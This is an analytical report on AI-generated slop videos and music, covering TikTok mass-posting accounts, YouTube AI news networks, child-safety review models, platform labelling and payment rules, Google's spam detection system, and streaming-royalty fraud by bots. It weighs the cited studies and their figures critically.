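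Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* (2026) called the change a step in the right direction but insufficient. Toddlers can't read a label wherever it is, and YouTube says that a label alone does not affect recommendations or earnings. The switch that Fairplay wants would help more, because a parent could set it once and not have to supervise. But it would work only if YouTube could reliably identify AI cartoons, which its automatic labelling was not designed to do.

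### Can software review the videos?

*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could spot risks to children aged about three to six in AI-generated videos. The videos came from TikTok, RedNote and YouTube and carried both an AI marking and a child-related tag. Three experts in child education defined 26 kinds of risk in six categories, and annotators checked 605 videos for them. Distorted bodies were among the most common problems. Missing safety cues and dangerous behaviour that a child might imitate were also fairly frequent.

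The researchers also built a system that reviews videos through repeated questions. One AI agent generates questions about possible risks, a second searches 64 frames from the video for answers, a third determines whether they need more evidence, and a fourth writes the report. The scores below have a maximum of 1 and fall when a system misses a risk or reports one that the experts did not.

| System | 26 specific risks | 6 broad categories |
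|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, alone | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| The same model with repeated questioning | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Repeated questioning helped the small model a lot, but even the best system was far from reliable at naming the specific risk. The models tested were small or older, and newer ones would probably do better.

Some errors arose because the system sampled only 64 evenly spaced frames from each video. In a ten-minute video, those frames are more than nine seconds apart, so the system could miss a baby swallowing a grape. Mi and colleagues also found that it could produce false positives, as when it mistook a cartoon pig's stiff movements for abnormal behaviour. On a platform the size of YouTube, such mistakes would affect many harmless cartoons.

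The test was easier than YouTube's task in one respect, because creators or platforms had already marked every video as AI-generated. YouTube would first have to find unmarked AI-generated videos, or review all children's videos for the same risks. Reviewing them all would not require knowing how each was made, and would also catch a dangerous road-safety song that a person had animated by hand.

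## TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos

TikTok opens on the For You feed, which often recommends videos from accounts the user does not follow, so it is a convenient place to try out AI videos in bulk. In June 2025, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues searched TikTok in Spain, Germany and Poland for hashtags such as #history, #health and #trump (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). About a quarter of the top 30 results contained AI-generated imagery, and accounts that specialized in AI content had posted more than 80% of it.

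The fullest study of TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI videos is *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (December 2025), by the non-profit AI Forensics, which named them "Agentic AI Accounts". Despite the name, there is little evidence that software runs the accounts by itself.

### How AI Forensics found the accounts

Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) trained a new TikTok account to look like it belonged to someone who enjoys AI videos. They opened a few dozen AI posts from accounts they already knew, then scrolled through the For You feed, watching apparent AI videos to the end and skipping everything else within five seconds. They did this for two hours a day on three days in July and early August 2025. They then used the account's watch history to list who had posted the AI videos.

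They found 383 accounts this way. From August 13 to September 13, a program visited 354 of them every day and recorded their posts, views and followers. It could not reliably track the other 29 because they had become inaccessible, had changed their names, or had TikTok pages that did not load consistently.

The sample isn't representative of AI accounts on TikTok. The feed quickly showed more of whatever trend the researchers watched, which they say biased the sample towards videos of women's bodies. They also ran the test account from Italy, which helps explain why 22% of the accounts they found were set to Italian. They could find only accounts that TikTok was already recommending, so the typical AI account is probably less successful than the ones they studied.

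### Posting more and being watched more

The 354 accounts had published 43,798 posts and received more than 4.5 billion views since they began. The report's results section says only 9,898 of the posts date from the study month, but its summary says all of them do. OECD's *AI-Generated Harmful Content Spreads Widely on TikTok* (2025), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, says the accounts got all 4.5 billion views in one month. That is very unlikely, because the ten most viewed accounts gained about 346 million views between them that month. The other 344 would have needed an average of 12 million each, nearly as many as the account in tenth place.

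Many of the accounts posted infrequently. During the month, 205 gained posts, 123 published nothing, and 26 ended with fewer posts than they had at the start. Only 61 posted more than once a day. The busiest, veritaswebb, made imitation news footage and uploaded 374 videos. The most posts by one account in a single day was 70.

Accounts that posted more did not get many more views. The correlation between number of posts and views was 0.20, so differences in posting account for only about 4% of the variation in views. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed. One account uploaded 187 videos, and only one of them passed 10,000 views. The most viewed account, lucyvision0, posted videos of animals and sports and gained 98 million views.

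The correlation does not show that mass posting is pointless, because it compares accounts that post different things. An operator wants to know whether 50 attempts at the same kind of video are more likely to produce a hit than five. The view counts also seem to include older videos. The account food.parody4 gained 19 million views in the month, although the report lists it as having no videos with more than 10,000 views. Posting correlated more strongly with follower growth (0.57).

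### Sexualized, racist and false videos

Almost a third of the accounts posted videos that sexualized women's bodies, and some of these videos showed figures with childlike features. The share across TikTok may be much lower because of how the researchers found the accounts. Half of the ten most active accounts posted such videos. None of the ten most viewed accounts did, and they mostly showed animals, toddlers and sensational stories.

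Several accounts existed only to copy a trend. Twenty-two specialized in videos of young women in crowded metro carriages, and in some of these, men from the crowd appear to assault them. Eight posted videos in which Orthodox Jews claim that Cyprus or another place was promised to them thousands of years ago. This trend began as satire, but some of the videos soon used antisemitic stereotypes. One of the eight accounts got almost 1.5 million views from 23 posts before it disappeared.

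The account realscarytok published invented news reports, some with the ABC News logo. By September 13 it had 85 million views on 1,333 videos. The account became inaccessible on October 17, but its operator had at least two others. By mid-November, 68 of the 383 accounts were inaccessible, and the researchers could not tell how many TikTok had removed and how many their owners had deleted.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found accounts posting anti-migrant AI videos aimed at people in the UK. The most popular video, with nearly 4 million views, shows South Asian people approaching the shore in a small boat. TikTok banned several of the accounts and said it removes 99% of prohibited content before any user reports it. That figure can't include prohibited videos that neither TikTok nor its users have noticed.

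Neither investigation measured what viewers believed, but Stanusch and colleagues searched the first 50 comments under each post for phrases such as "is this real". Among posts with comments, 16.5% had at least one comment that mentioned AI or questioned the video, and the share was highest for political and news-style accounts. The search used mostly English phrases, so it probably missed some doubters.

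### What TikTok pays for

TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for popular videos, but many AI accounts don't qualify. An account needs more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must be at least a minute long, have a resolution of 1080p and get at least 1,000 views. Stanusch and colleagues checked how many of the 354 accounts met these conditions:

| Condition | Accounts remaining |
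|---|---|
| Followed for the month | 354 |
| More than 10,000 followers | 129 |
| Also 100,000 views in 30 days | 89 |
| Also at least one video longer than a minute | 62 |

Thirteen percent of the accounts' videos were eligible. Most of the rest were too short, because video generators usually produced clips of five to eight seconds.

The researchers estimated that 10,289 of the videos cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to make, or roughly 80 cents to $2.50 each. The total per account ranged from $1 to $1,237. The estimate uses list prices, so the actual cost would be lower if accounts used free trials and higher if they discarded some attempts.

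A video long enough to earn money costs more. Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok’s Creator Rewards Program* cites an estimate that creators typically earn $0.40 to $1.00 or more per 1,000 views. TikTok counts only "qualified" views, which come from the For You feed and last more than five seconds. At the 2025 prices of three video generators, a one-minute video would break even as follows:

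| Generator | Cost of one minute | Qualified views needed at $0.40 per 1,000 | At $1.00 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Wan 2.5 (fast version), $0.08 a second | $4.80 | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Google's Veo 3 (fast version), $0.15 a second | $9.00 | 22,500 | 9,000 |
| Google's Veo 3, $0.40 a second | $24.00 | 60,000 | 24,000 |

Six of the ten most active accounts averaged fewer than 8,000 views per post. At the lower rate, they would have lost money on a typical one-minute video even with the cheapest generator. But a video with a million qualified views would earn at least $400, enough to make 83 one-minute videos with that generator. An operator can therefore lose money on nearly every video and still profit overall if one becomes a hit before the budget runs out.

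Some operators got past the one-minute minimum for payment by repeating a story. In one video, children fall into a hole, get buried under cement and are rescued by a cat. The story lasts 35 seconds and then starts again with slightly different pictures. Many generators return several versions of a clip for the same prompt, and the operator had apparently joined two of them instead of choosing the better one. TikTok (2024) had said that its payment formula would reward clear, engaging content and not favour accounts with "an excessive amount of videos".

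It is unclear whether TikTok still pays for fully AI-generated videos. Storrito, which sells a tool for posting Instagram Stories, says that the programme's ban on content with "minimal original input" effectively excludes them. FluxNote says that original videos qualify "whether human-made or AI-assisted". Both could be right if TikTok distinguishes fully generated videos from those made partly with AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the policies of 40 platforms in spring 2025 and found that few had rules about paying for AI content.

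NewsGuard examined 73 accounts that posted large quantities of videos on subjects such as taxes, pensions and immigration. It found that 61 met the thresholds and could qualify for the programme, but it did not establish whether TikTok had paid them.

Other accounts tried to make money in other ways. Twelve posted advertisements or sponsored content (the report prints "125" because a footnote number follows the 12). Two of these had switched to promoting health supplements, and their engagement fell steeply. Thirty-eight accounts, possibly including some of the twelve, used their profiles to send people to AI tools or paid courses on making "viral" videos.

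### Ready-made prompts

Stanusch and colleagues found one such tool, Yapper.so, through a link on realscarytok's profile. The tool's home page reads "Make Viral AI content". Customers browse example videos, some shown with view and like counts, then pick a prompt and send it to a video generator without leaving the site. Reusing a prompt saves them money as well as time, because generators also charge for failed attempts.

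The examples of successful videos that customers can use as a starting point include several deepfakes of Donald Trump and a racist, violent video in which a Black man massages an elderly woman's neck, then throws her into a wall.

Yapper.so advertises that customers will earn more from the videos than they spend making them. The AI Forensics figures give reason to doubt this, since so few videos qualified for payment. The site also publishes glowing reviews from customers, at least two of whom promote Yapper.so on their own profiles. The seller of a prompt gets paid even if the prompt stops working, which may happen when thousands of people buy it.

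TikTok offers advertisers something similar. *TikTok adds new AI creation tools for marketers* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes TikTok's Symphony Agent, which generates new promotions based on trending campaigns. A week later, TikTok opened a hub for other companies' AI advertising tools (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok launches Agentic Hub*).

### Are the accounts really agentic?

In their earlier report, Stanusch and colleagues define an AI agent as an autonomous program that performs specific tasks. They describe how a group of agents could research trends, make posts and schedule them from a single prompt. But they classified accounts by what appeared on their pages, without seeing the software behind them, so an account could count as "agentic" even if a person typed every prompt and operated every tool manually.

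The accounts show some signs of automation. Many posted steadily, and most videos on the ten most viewed accounts seemed to come from the same prompt or a slightly edited one. Uploading seventy posts in a day by hand would be tedious, though a person could prepare them over a week and schedule them.

Other signs suggest that people run the accounts. Some operators removed AI hashtags from a post for a day and then put them back. Others switched an account's subject, or stitched two renderings together to pass a payment threshold. Software could do any of this, but so could a person with a phone. Of the 205 accounts that gained posts during the month, 144 posted no more than once a day, which one person could manage. Stanusch and colleagues call the operators "semi-automated content creators", which fits the evidence better than "agentic".

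### Larry, an agent that reads its own statistics

The best-documented case of an AI agent adjusting its posts based on how earlier ones performed comes from app marketing. Oliver Henry, who developed the interior design app Snugly, disliked promoting it on TikTok. In early 2026 he set up an agent named Larry using OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents on one's own computer.

Luminary Lane's *Oliver Henry's Larry on OpenClaw* (2026) describes a daily cycle:

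1. Larry looks at competitors' TikTok accounts.
2. It generates a slideshow, typically of AI-redecorated rooms with text on top, and uploads it.
3. It reads the results through Postiz, a posting and analytics service, and checks the app's revenue.
4. It changes the next slideshows based on what brought in customers.

Henry has published the instructions for other people's agents to follow. Open Skill Index's *tiktok-app-marketing* reproduces them, including a "daily feedback loop" that depends on the statistics from Postiz. No software is known to have revised its own prompts in this way for the image Pages, news sites and children's channels described earlier.

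Larry is still not fully autonomous. It uploads each slideshow as a draft, and Henry adds a popular sound and publishes it, which takes about 60 seconds a day according to Luminary Lane. He can reject a bad slideshow before publishing. GrowwStacks, which tested OpenClaw on TikTok for 30 days, also recommends that a person choose the music and approve each post. Unlike most slop accounts, Larry aims for revenue as well as views, so a slideshow that gets millions of views but sells no subscriptions would be a failure.

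The reported results are 8 million views in one week and $714 a month in subscriptions. Postiz's *How an AI Agent Got Millions of TikTok Views in One Week* puts the revenue at over $588 a month, from two apps. Postiz sells the service that Larry depends on, and Henry's article about Larry contained disclosed affiliate links to that service, according to gu-log (2026). Nobody has compared Larry with an agent that posts just as often but ignores the statistics. The case shows that the loop can run, but one lucky slideshow could account for much of its success.

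### Labels and EU law

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI videos. Of 25,150 posts in the AI Forensics sample from accounts that published only AI content, 55% had no label. Creators used TikTok's official label on 30% of the posts and disclosed AI in the caption of another 12%. TikTok itself labelled 1.4%. A tenth of creators labelled all their posts, while almost 30% labelled none. Some of the unlabelled videos were cartoons or otherwise unrealistic, so not all of the 55% broke TikTok's rule.

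Labels can inform viewers and also help TikTok filter videos. TikTok has introduced a setting for seeing less AI content, but it can work only on videos that TikTok recognizes as AI-generated. Stanusch and colleagues found no relevant correlation between a label and a video's reach, so creators in their sample who labeled their AI videos did not seem to lose reach by doing so.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two duties that the European Union's AI Act has imposed since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide AI generators must put machine-readable marks in the output, and people and businesses that use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

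The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated material that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 add that the subject only has to be something that could plausibly exist. A realistic report of an invented explosion would therefore count, while a video of a dragon generally would not. The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which would cover many TikTok users but presumably not accounts that earn money.

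TikTok's own responsibilities as a distributor come mainly from the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health. The law lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not strictly require them. An unlabelled deepfake on TikTok therefore does not prove that the company has broken the law, and Rijsbosch and colleagues did not try to judge whether it had.

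They did test how well labelling works on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. On September 21, 2026, they used ten AI tools to make realistic pictures and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them and checked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Nearly all the files contained standard signals that they were AI-generated. TikTok did not label either of the files made with OpenAI's tools, although both carried a type of metadata that TikTok says it checks.

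The researchers also collected 10,722 posts in late August, using 15 search terms linked to public risks, such as "war" and "flood", and five linked to AI. Three researchers examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, and only 14 of these (33%) had a platform label. The sample is too small to rank the four platforms, with about 11 deepfakes per platform, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes.

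The 33% doesn't mean that labelling has become worse since 2025, because the new audit looked for deepfakes on risky subjects and did not count captions as labels, whereas AI Forensics looked at everything posted by the accounts it studied. Automatic labelling has probably improved, since creators applied about 96% of the official AI labels in the 2025 sample but only 37% of those that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok.

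### Kapwing's count for a new account

In June 2026, Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* said that 59% of the videos TikTok shows a new user are AI slop. Kapwing had opened one new account and classified 294 of the first 500 videos in its For You feed as slop. A subheading in the report says "One in Three", which contradicts this count. Kapwing had earlier run the same experiment on YouTube Shorts and found 104 slop videos, or 21%.

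Kapwing describes slop as careless, low-quality AI content made to farm views or sway opinion, but it counted every video with obvious AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with AI-generated scripts and voices. This method would include a carefully made AI animation and miss an AI video good enough to pass as real.

The result also comes from a single account. AI Forensics steered a feed towards AI videos by watching some to the end and skipping the rest. Kapwing does not say how long its researcher watched each video, so pausing to examine suspected slop may have brought more of it. Kapwing also sells video editing tools and benefits from the publicity a striking number brings. Repeating the test with several accounts in different countries would show whether 59% is typical.

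In a different test, Kapwing looked at 2,000 featured videos on the pages of child-related hashtags and classified 57.4% as slop. For #cartoonkids, it was 97 out of 100. The report says that nearly 60% of the videos served to children are slop, but the test covered only videos that someone would find by opening the hashtag pages. Kapwing did not test what TikTok recommends to a child.

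## AI-generated news channels on YouTube and the platform's response

AI-generated news channels on YouTube imitate television bulletins or political commentary. A language model usually writes the script, and a synthetic voice reads it. Like the mass-produced clips on TikTok, the videos are cheap to make, but some last half an hour and can collect far more watch time.

On January 2, 2026, a channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port in Mykolaiv, Ukraine. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* identifies Expert News as one of 26 connected channels. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), an Atlantic Council group that investigates online manipulation, published it that March.

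### The network covering the war in Ukraine

The channels published in English and Russian, often under names containing "news", "report" or "fact". DFRLab did not identify their owners and grouped the channels by shared features. Some published nearly identical videos with the same thumbnails, and videos on "Word Power 360" still carried the branding of another channel, "Top Stories Now". Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. Several also shifted their coverage in parallel from Armenia and Azerbaijan, their main subject in the summer and autumn of 2025, to Ukraine.

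The leftover branding and the shared pauses are hard to explain without some coordination. The changes of subject are weaker evidence, because unrelated channels also follow the news. The 26 channels may therefore belong to several operators who share or copy material.

Synthetic voices narrated most of the videos, and five channels had AI-generated presenters at digital news desks. On at least one channel, the video descriptions still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits, so apparently nobody had read them before publication. The videos summarized real negotiations and real unrest in Iran, then reported invented events, such as strikes on military infrastructure in Rzeszów, Poland, in the same tone.

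The 26 channels had nearly 2 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them from one channel. Lifetime views can also include videos from before a channel turned to AI news, so it is unknown how many views the AI-generated war coverage received. The oldest account dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone repurposed the older accounts in 2025.

### Money or politics?

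DFRLab says the changes of subject are consistent with an operator testing which conflicts get the most engagement. It saw ads on the videos but could not determine whether the channels belonged to YouTube's payment programme. YouTube can show ads on channels outside the programme and keep the money, so the ads do not prove that the operators earned anything.

The Russian-language videos are harder to explain commercially. YouTube stopped showing ads to users in Russia in March 2022 and does not pay accounts based there. Views from Russia would therefore earn no advertising money, though views from Russian speakers elsewhere in Europe could.

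There is no direct evidence of a state operation either. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists 24 YouTube channels that the company closed and linked to Russia. They criticized Armenia, Ukraine and the West in four languages, including English and Russian. Their subjects are similar to those of the network that DFRLab found, but nothing connects them to it.

DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) describes partisan AI videos that reached millions of viewers before YouTube suspended most of the channels. The Canadian Press (2025) found other channels on Canadian politics that hired presenters. Two of them published both left-leaning and right-leaning videos, which suggests they were seeking views rather than promoting a party. In Britain, a study found more than 150 anonymous channels that posted fake stories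 about the Labour party and had 1.2 billion views in total, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2025).

### Invented collapse in Democratic-led states

In January 2026, Donald Trump reposted two clips from the YouTube channel @MeganWright62 claiming that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. CNN debunked the claim (Stan, 2026, *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*). Other channels claimed that Ford and GM were closing their California plants, although neither company had operated a factory in the state for decades.

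Tani (2026), in *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia*, examined a YouTube channel called New York Reports. One of its videos, which had nearly 300,000 views, said that Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida and taking 16 billion with it. The makers had combined unrelated stories about a branch closing in Iowa and a large new office in South Florida. YouTube removed New York Reports and similar channels for spam after Tani sent it examples. California Governor Gavin Newsom's office says it worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts that the company has removed since January.

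Some operators replaced the synthetic presenters with people. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) traced a network of "ghost creators", hired actors who posed as independent commentators and read scripts that appeared to be at least partly AI-generated. The researchers Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham, whose company Riddance AI tracks AI-made content, had noticed the same music and phrases on around a dozen channels. Seven channels used the line "here's the part that should stop you cold." The network had more than 45 million views.

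Evidence linked the channels to Caleb Chan, a recent University of Chicago graduate whose company, Virelox, had promised clients viral videos for less than the cost of advertising. One actor confirmed that he was paid through a broker and named it as "Casgains", Chan's other business. A casting notice offered $26 per video. An internal dashboard tracked the channels' statistics and labelled the channels "anti-Dem".

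Chan told Tani that his company took no money from campaigns or political organisations. His earlier posts were mostly about growth. In one, he claimed that 26 accounts using the same hashtag within ten minutes could make YouTube treat a subject as breaking news. He said he had tested this nine times, but nobody has verified the claim. After YouTube closed 20 channels, Chan presented himself as an opponent of "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). He may hold those views and still have chosen the subject because it made money.

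One presenter's switch between channels also suggests a commercial motive. "Felmon" hosted an anti-Trump channel until May, when fewer of its videos were doing well. Weeks later the same man was attacking Democrats on New York Reports. But Chan denies any connection with New York Reports, so the presenter may just be an actor who found another client.

### Why invented events can outperform real ones

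An operator who invents closures can announce one every day without doing any reporting, and can choose whichever company and politician the audience reacts to most. No other channel has the invented story, whereas every local station can report a real closure.

Often the only false part of a video is the title, which attracts the click. According to The Next Web, Riddance analysed 622 transcripts from the ghost creators and found that most of the underlying claims tracked real reporting. One title said that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking because Hilton was deliberately closing hotels worth $800 million. The video never claimed that he was panicking, and Tani found that it argued the opposite.

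A false title can increase total watch time even if it disappoints viewers. The average watch time per thumbnail shown is the click-through rate multiplied by the average time viewers stay after clicking. If 4% of people click on an accurate title and watch for six minutes, while 8% click on a false one and watch for four, then for every 1,000 people who see the thumbnail, the accurate title produces 240 minutes of viewing and the false one produces 320.

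The scripts may also keep people waiting for the event in the title. Many of the ghost creators' videos began with a vague anecdote, sometimes about the politician's birth. Viewer surveys correct for this only if people notice the deception.

Invented stories can attract a large audience. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found 26 channels that mixed false claims and AI slop about the trial of the rapper Sean "Diddy" Combs. Their roughly 900 videos received nearly 70 million views in a year, or about 78,000 each. A separate Indicator investigation found 24 channels of mostly AI-generated legal, courtroom and police videos with more than 1.7 billion views. Neither investigation compared these videos with accurate ones on the same subjects. A better test of whether false claims attract more views would show the same video to some viewers with a true title and to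 others with a false one.

### Kapwing's estimate of the scale

News is a small part of the AI slop on YouTube. The most widely quoted figures for AI slop on the platform overall come from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, published in November 2025 with data from October. Kapwing viewed 500 Shorts on one new account and classified 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive, nonsensical videos that are often made with AI. The categories can overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. The test did not cover YouTube's other recommendations.

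Kapwing also looked at the 100 top trending channels in each country. According to Daily Dot, 278 of the 15,000 channels (1.9%) were AI slop, and together they had 63 billion views, 221 million subscribers and an estimated $117 million in annual revenue. The 1.9% share is compatible with the figure for a new user's feed, because that feed can contain many videos from channels that never reach a national top 100.

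Kapwing based the revenue figure on estimates from Social Blade, not on channels' accounts. Social Blade, a statistics site, multiplies a channel's annual views by an assumed payment per 1,000 views to give a range, and Kapwing used the midpoint. The most viewed slop channel was India's Bandar Apna Dost, which shows a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views and an estimated income of $4.25 million a year, or $2.05 per 1,000 views. The estimate for a South Korean channel in the study works out at $2.00 per 1,000. Advertising prices in the two countries are unlikely to be so similar, so Social Blade probably applied one standard range to both.

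The total depends heavily on that rate. If all 63 billion views came within a year, the channels would earn:

| Average payment per 1,000 views | Annual income |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | $6.3 million |
| $0.50 | $31.5 million |
| $1.86 (implied by Kapwing's total) | $117 million |
| $4.00 | $252 million |

YouTube pays differently for Shorts and long videos, and some of the channels may not be in the payment programme at all. Kapwing writes that the channels may be making millions "if they're monetizing their views", but reports of its estimates have tended to omit that condition. Fortune (2026) reported that top slop channels for children "have earned" over $4.25 million a year, which appears to be the estimate for the monkey channel. The estimates also leave out other income. The South Korean channel, for example, had what looked like an affiliate link to an online shop.

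### Changing what YouTube pays for

YouTube has tried to make AI slop less profitable without banning AI. IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), a Columbia University report, argues that modest changes to ranking and payment rules can alter creators' incentives. This is plausible, but new rules alone are not evidence that creators have responded to them.

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule against "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and specified that the rule covered mass-produced videos. Reviewers judge the channel as a whole, so a few bad videos can cost it all its advertising income. YouTube called this a "minor update", which seems accurate because an earlier version of the policy already excluded "templated, mass-produced or programmatically generated content". The rule does not exclude AI as such, and YouTube said at the time that using AI tools to improve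 storytelling would not affect eligibility, according to PPC Land.

In his annual letter the following January, *From the CEO* (2026), YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, listed "Managing AI slop" among four areas of AI that the company must get right. He promised to build on YouTube's existing systems against spam and clickbait. News reports, including Bloomberg's *YouTube CEO Says Battling ‘AI Slop’ Top a Priority in 2026* (2026), described fighting slop as a top priority, though the letter does not use that phrase.

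That month, 16 of the 100 most-subscribed slop channels on Kapwing's list lost their videos. They had 4.7 billion views, 35 million subscribers and estimated earnings of $9.8 million a year, according to Net Influencer. Eleven channels disappeared, while five still existed but were empty. Their owners may have deleted the videos themselves. Creator Handbook reports that YouTube attributed the removals to its rules on spam and deception. The 16 channels had about 7.5% of the views that Kapwing counted, but that figure covers past views and doesn't measure how much viewing the removals prevented.

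In July 2026 YouTube divided the "inauthentic content" rule into three categories that it will not pay for, which Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content* (2026) sets out:

- generic or repetitive videos, such as templated stories with little variation
- unsatisfying or off-putting videos, including realistic footage that tricks viewers into believing in a fake disaster or celebrity death
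- AI personas that pose as human experts on health, law, finance or politics

YouTube again said that the policy had not changed. Matt Halprin, its head of trust and safety, said the categories determine payment, not whether a video can stay online, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. They apply whether or not the creator used AI. A suspended creator has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days.

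Losing YouTube's payments deters producers who depend on them, especially because YouTube can also withhold money it has not yet paid out. But the penalty may come too late. At $2 per 1,000 views, a video with a $26 actor covers the actor's fee after 13,000 views, and one of the ghost creators' videos about Mamdani had 474,000. A channel can make many such videos before a reviewer looks at it. The rule also has little effect on anyone who earns money from affiliate links or outside clients, or who wants political influence.

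Fake experts can also avoid the rule on AI personas by hiring a human presenter. Riddance thought the ghost creators used actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels. YouTube removed those channels under its spam rules after a journalist published their names.

### Did YouTube remove 130,000 channels?

In the summer of 2026, several outlets reported that a Google system had closed 130,000 AI spam channels in six months, including Outlook Respawn in *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (July 22, 2026). The number comes from Google, in the abstract of *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026). They say the system closed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels on "a major Online Video Platform", which they do not name.

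Two other versions of the work omit the 130,000 figure. An abstract with the same title by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) gives results from an evaluation dataset instead, and the full paper, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, refers to "test data". Despite its headline, Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* warns readers not to treat the paper as a confirmed description of YouTube's live system. YouTube is the obvious candidate for the platform involved, since Google owns it, but the claim that it removed 130,000 channels is an inference from one version of an abstract.

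The paper explains how such a system works:

1. One program looks for accounts that seem to share an operator or a script, using signals such as their technical infrastructure and the timing of their activity.
2. Another looks for repetitive, templated videos and inhumanly fast uploading.
3. Where both find a match, a language model reads summaries of the videos and judges the channel.
4. The system acts automatically when the model is confident and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers.

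The method suits AI slop because a generator can make every video slightly different, so filters that search for exact copies miss them. The method could also have found the Ukraine network, whose channels shared videos and schedules. Mathur and colleagues do not report whether people watched less slop afterwards.

### Human creators caught by mistake

Some human creators say that YouTube's campaign has hurt them too. "Faceless" channels, whose makers never appear on camera, existed long before generative AI and include narrated explainers and ambient videos. Constantin reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on screen, so faceless creators can lose viewers even if they make everything themselves. A visible face is a poor test of human authorship, because a channel can pay an actor $26 to read an AI script on camera.

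YouTube has tested asking viewers to rate on a five-point scale whether a video seems like AI slop. Viewers may give a polished fake bulletin a better score than a plain slideshow made by a person. If YouTube ranked videos by these ratings, producers would have a reason to make slop that is harder to recognize. Constantin also reports a concern that Google could use the ratings to train its own video models, though there is no evidence that it has.

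Mathur and colleagues designed their system to target coordinated groups so that it would spare individuals. They say that less than 1% of its decisions were overturned. If that rate applied to the 50,000 clusters, up to 500 would be mistakes. Louderback, who writes a newsletter about online creators, points out that the rate counts only people who appealed and won. He also warns that ordinary studios can look like slop factories because they share templates and upload schedules between channels. The average cluster had only 2.6 channels, so some may have belonged to one person with a second channel, though nobody outside Google can tell how many.

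YouTube has a conflict of interest in policing AI videos. It earns money from ads on popular videos, including slop that it hasn't caught, and it alone decides how strictly to enforce its rules. Critics also see a contradiction in the company policing AI videos while supplying the tools to make them, which more than a million channels a day used in December 2025, according to Mohan's letter. This is a less serious problem, because YouTube can consistently offer the tools and refuse to pay for mass-produced videos.

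### How to tell whether enforcement works

The number of channels removed is a poor measure of viewing, because operators can open new ones. Chan wrote that he lost 95% of his channels in January, but by April he claimed to be running more than 106. DFRLab saw new channels with the same signs of AI production appear as others became unavailable, and 23 of its original 26 channels were still active when it published.

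The most useful figure would be the share of all watch time that goes to AI slop each month. YouTube could draw a random sample of viewing, weighted by watch time, and have independent reviewers classify the videos under a fixed definition. The sample would automatically include replacement channels. Watch time would be a better measure than public views, which YouTube redefined in August 2026. The reviewers would need to check for AI scripts as well as AI images, because otherwise channels that switched to human actors but kept using AI scripts would be counted as a reduction in slop.

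To test whether the payment rules themselves made a difference, YouTube could compare channels just before and after they lost their income with similar channels it had not yet reviewed. If the operators uploaded less and did not reappear under other names, the incentive mattered. YouTube would also need to publish how many suspended creators turned out to be human and how long their appeals took. It has all this data but has not released it.

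## AI-generated songs played by bots

Operators of AI news channels needed people to click, but some operators on music streaming services have used bots to play their own AI-generated songs. These bots are programs that log in as subscribers and play tracks that nobody hears. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, collected about $8 million in royalties this way between 2017 and 2024.

### The royalty pool

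Spotify, Apple Music and similar services each share their revenue every month with artists, record labels, songwriters and music publishers (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*). They do not pay a fixed price per play. Under the pro-rata model, a track that gets 1% of all plays gets 1% of the royalty pool.

False plays therefore take money from everyone else. Suppose a service has $1 million to share in a month and its subscribers play 200 million songs. Someone then adds 2 million plays by bots:

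| | Without bots | With bots |
|---|---|---|
| Total plays | 200 million | 202 million |
| Payment per play | 0.500¢ | 0.495¢ |
| Musician with 1 million real plays | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Owner of the bots' songs | $0 | $9,901 |

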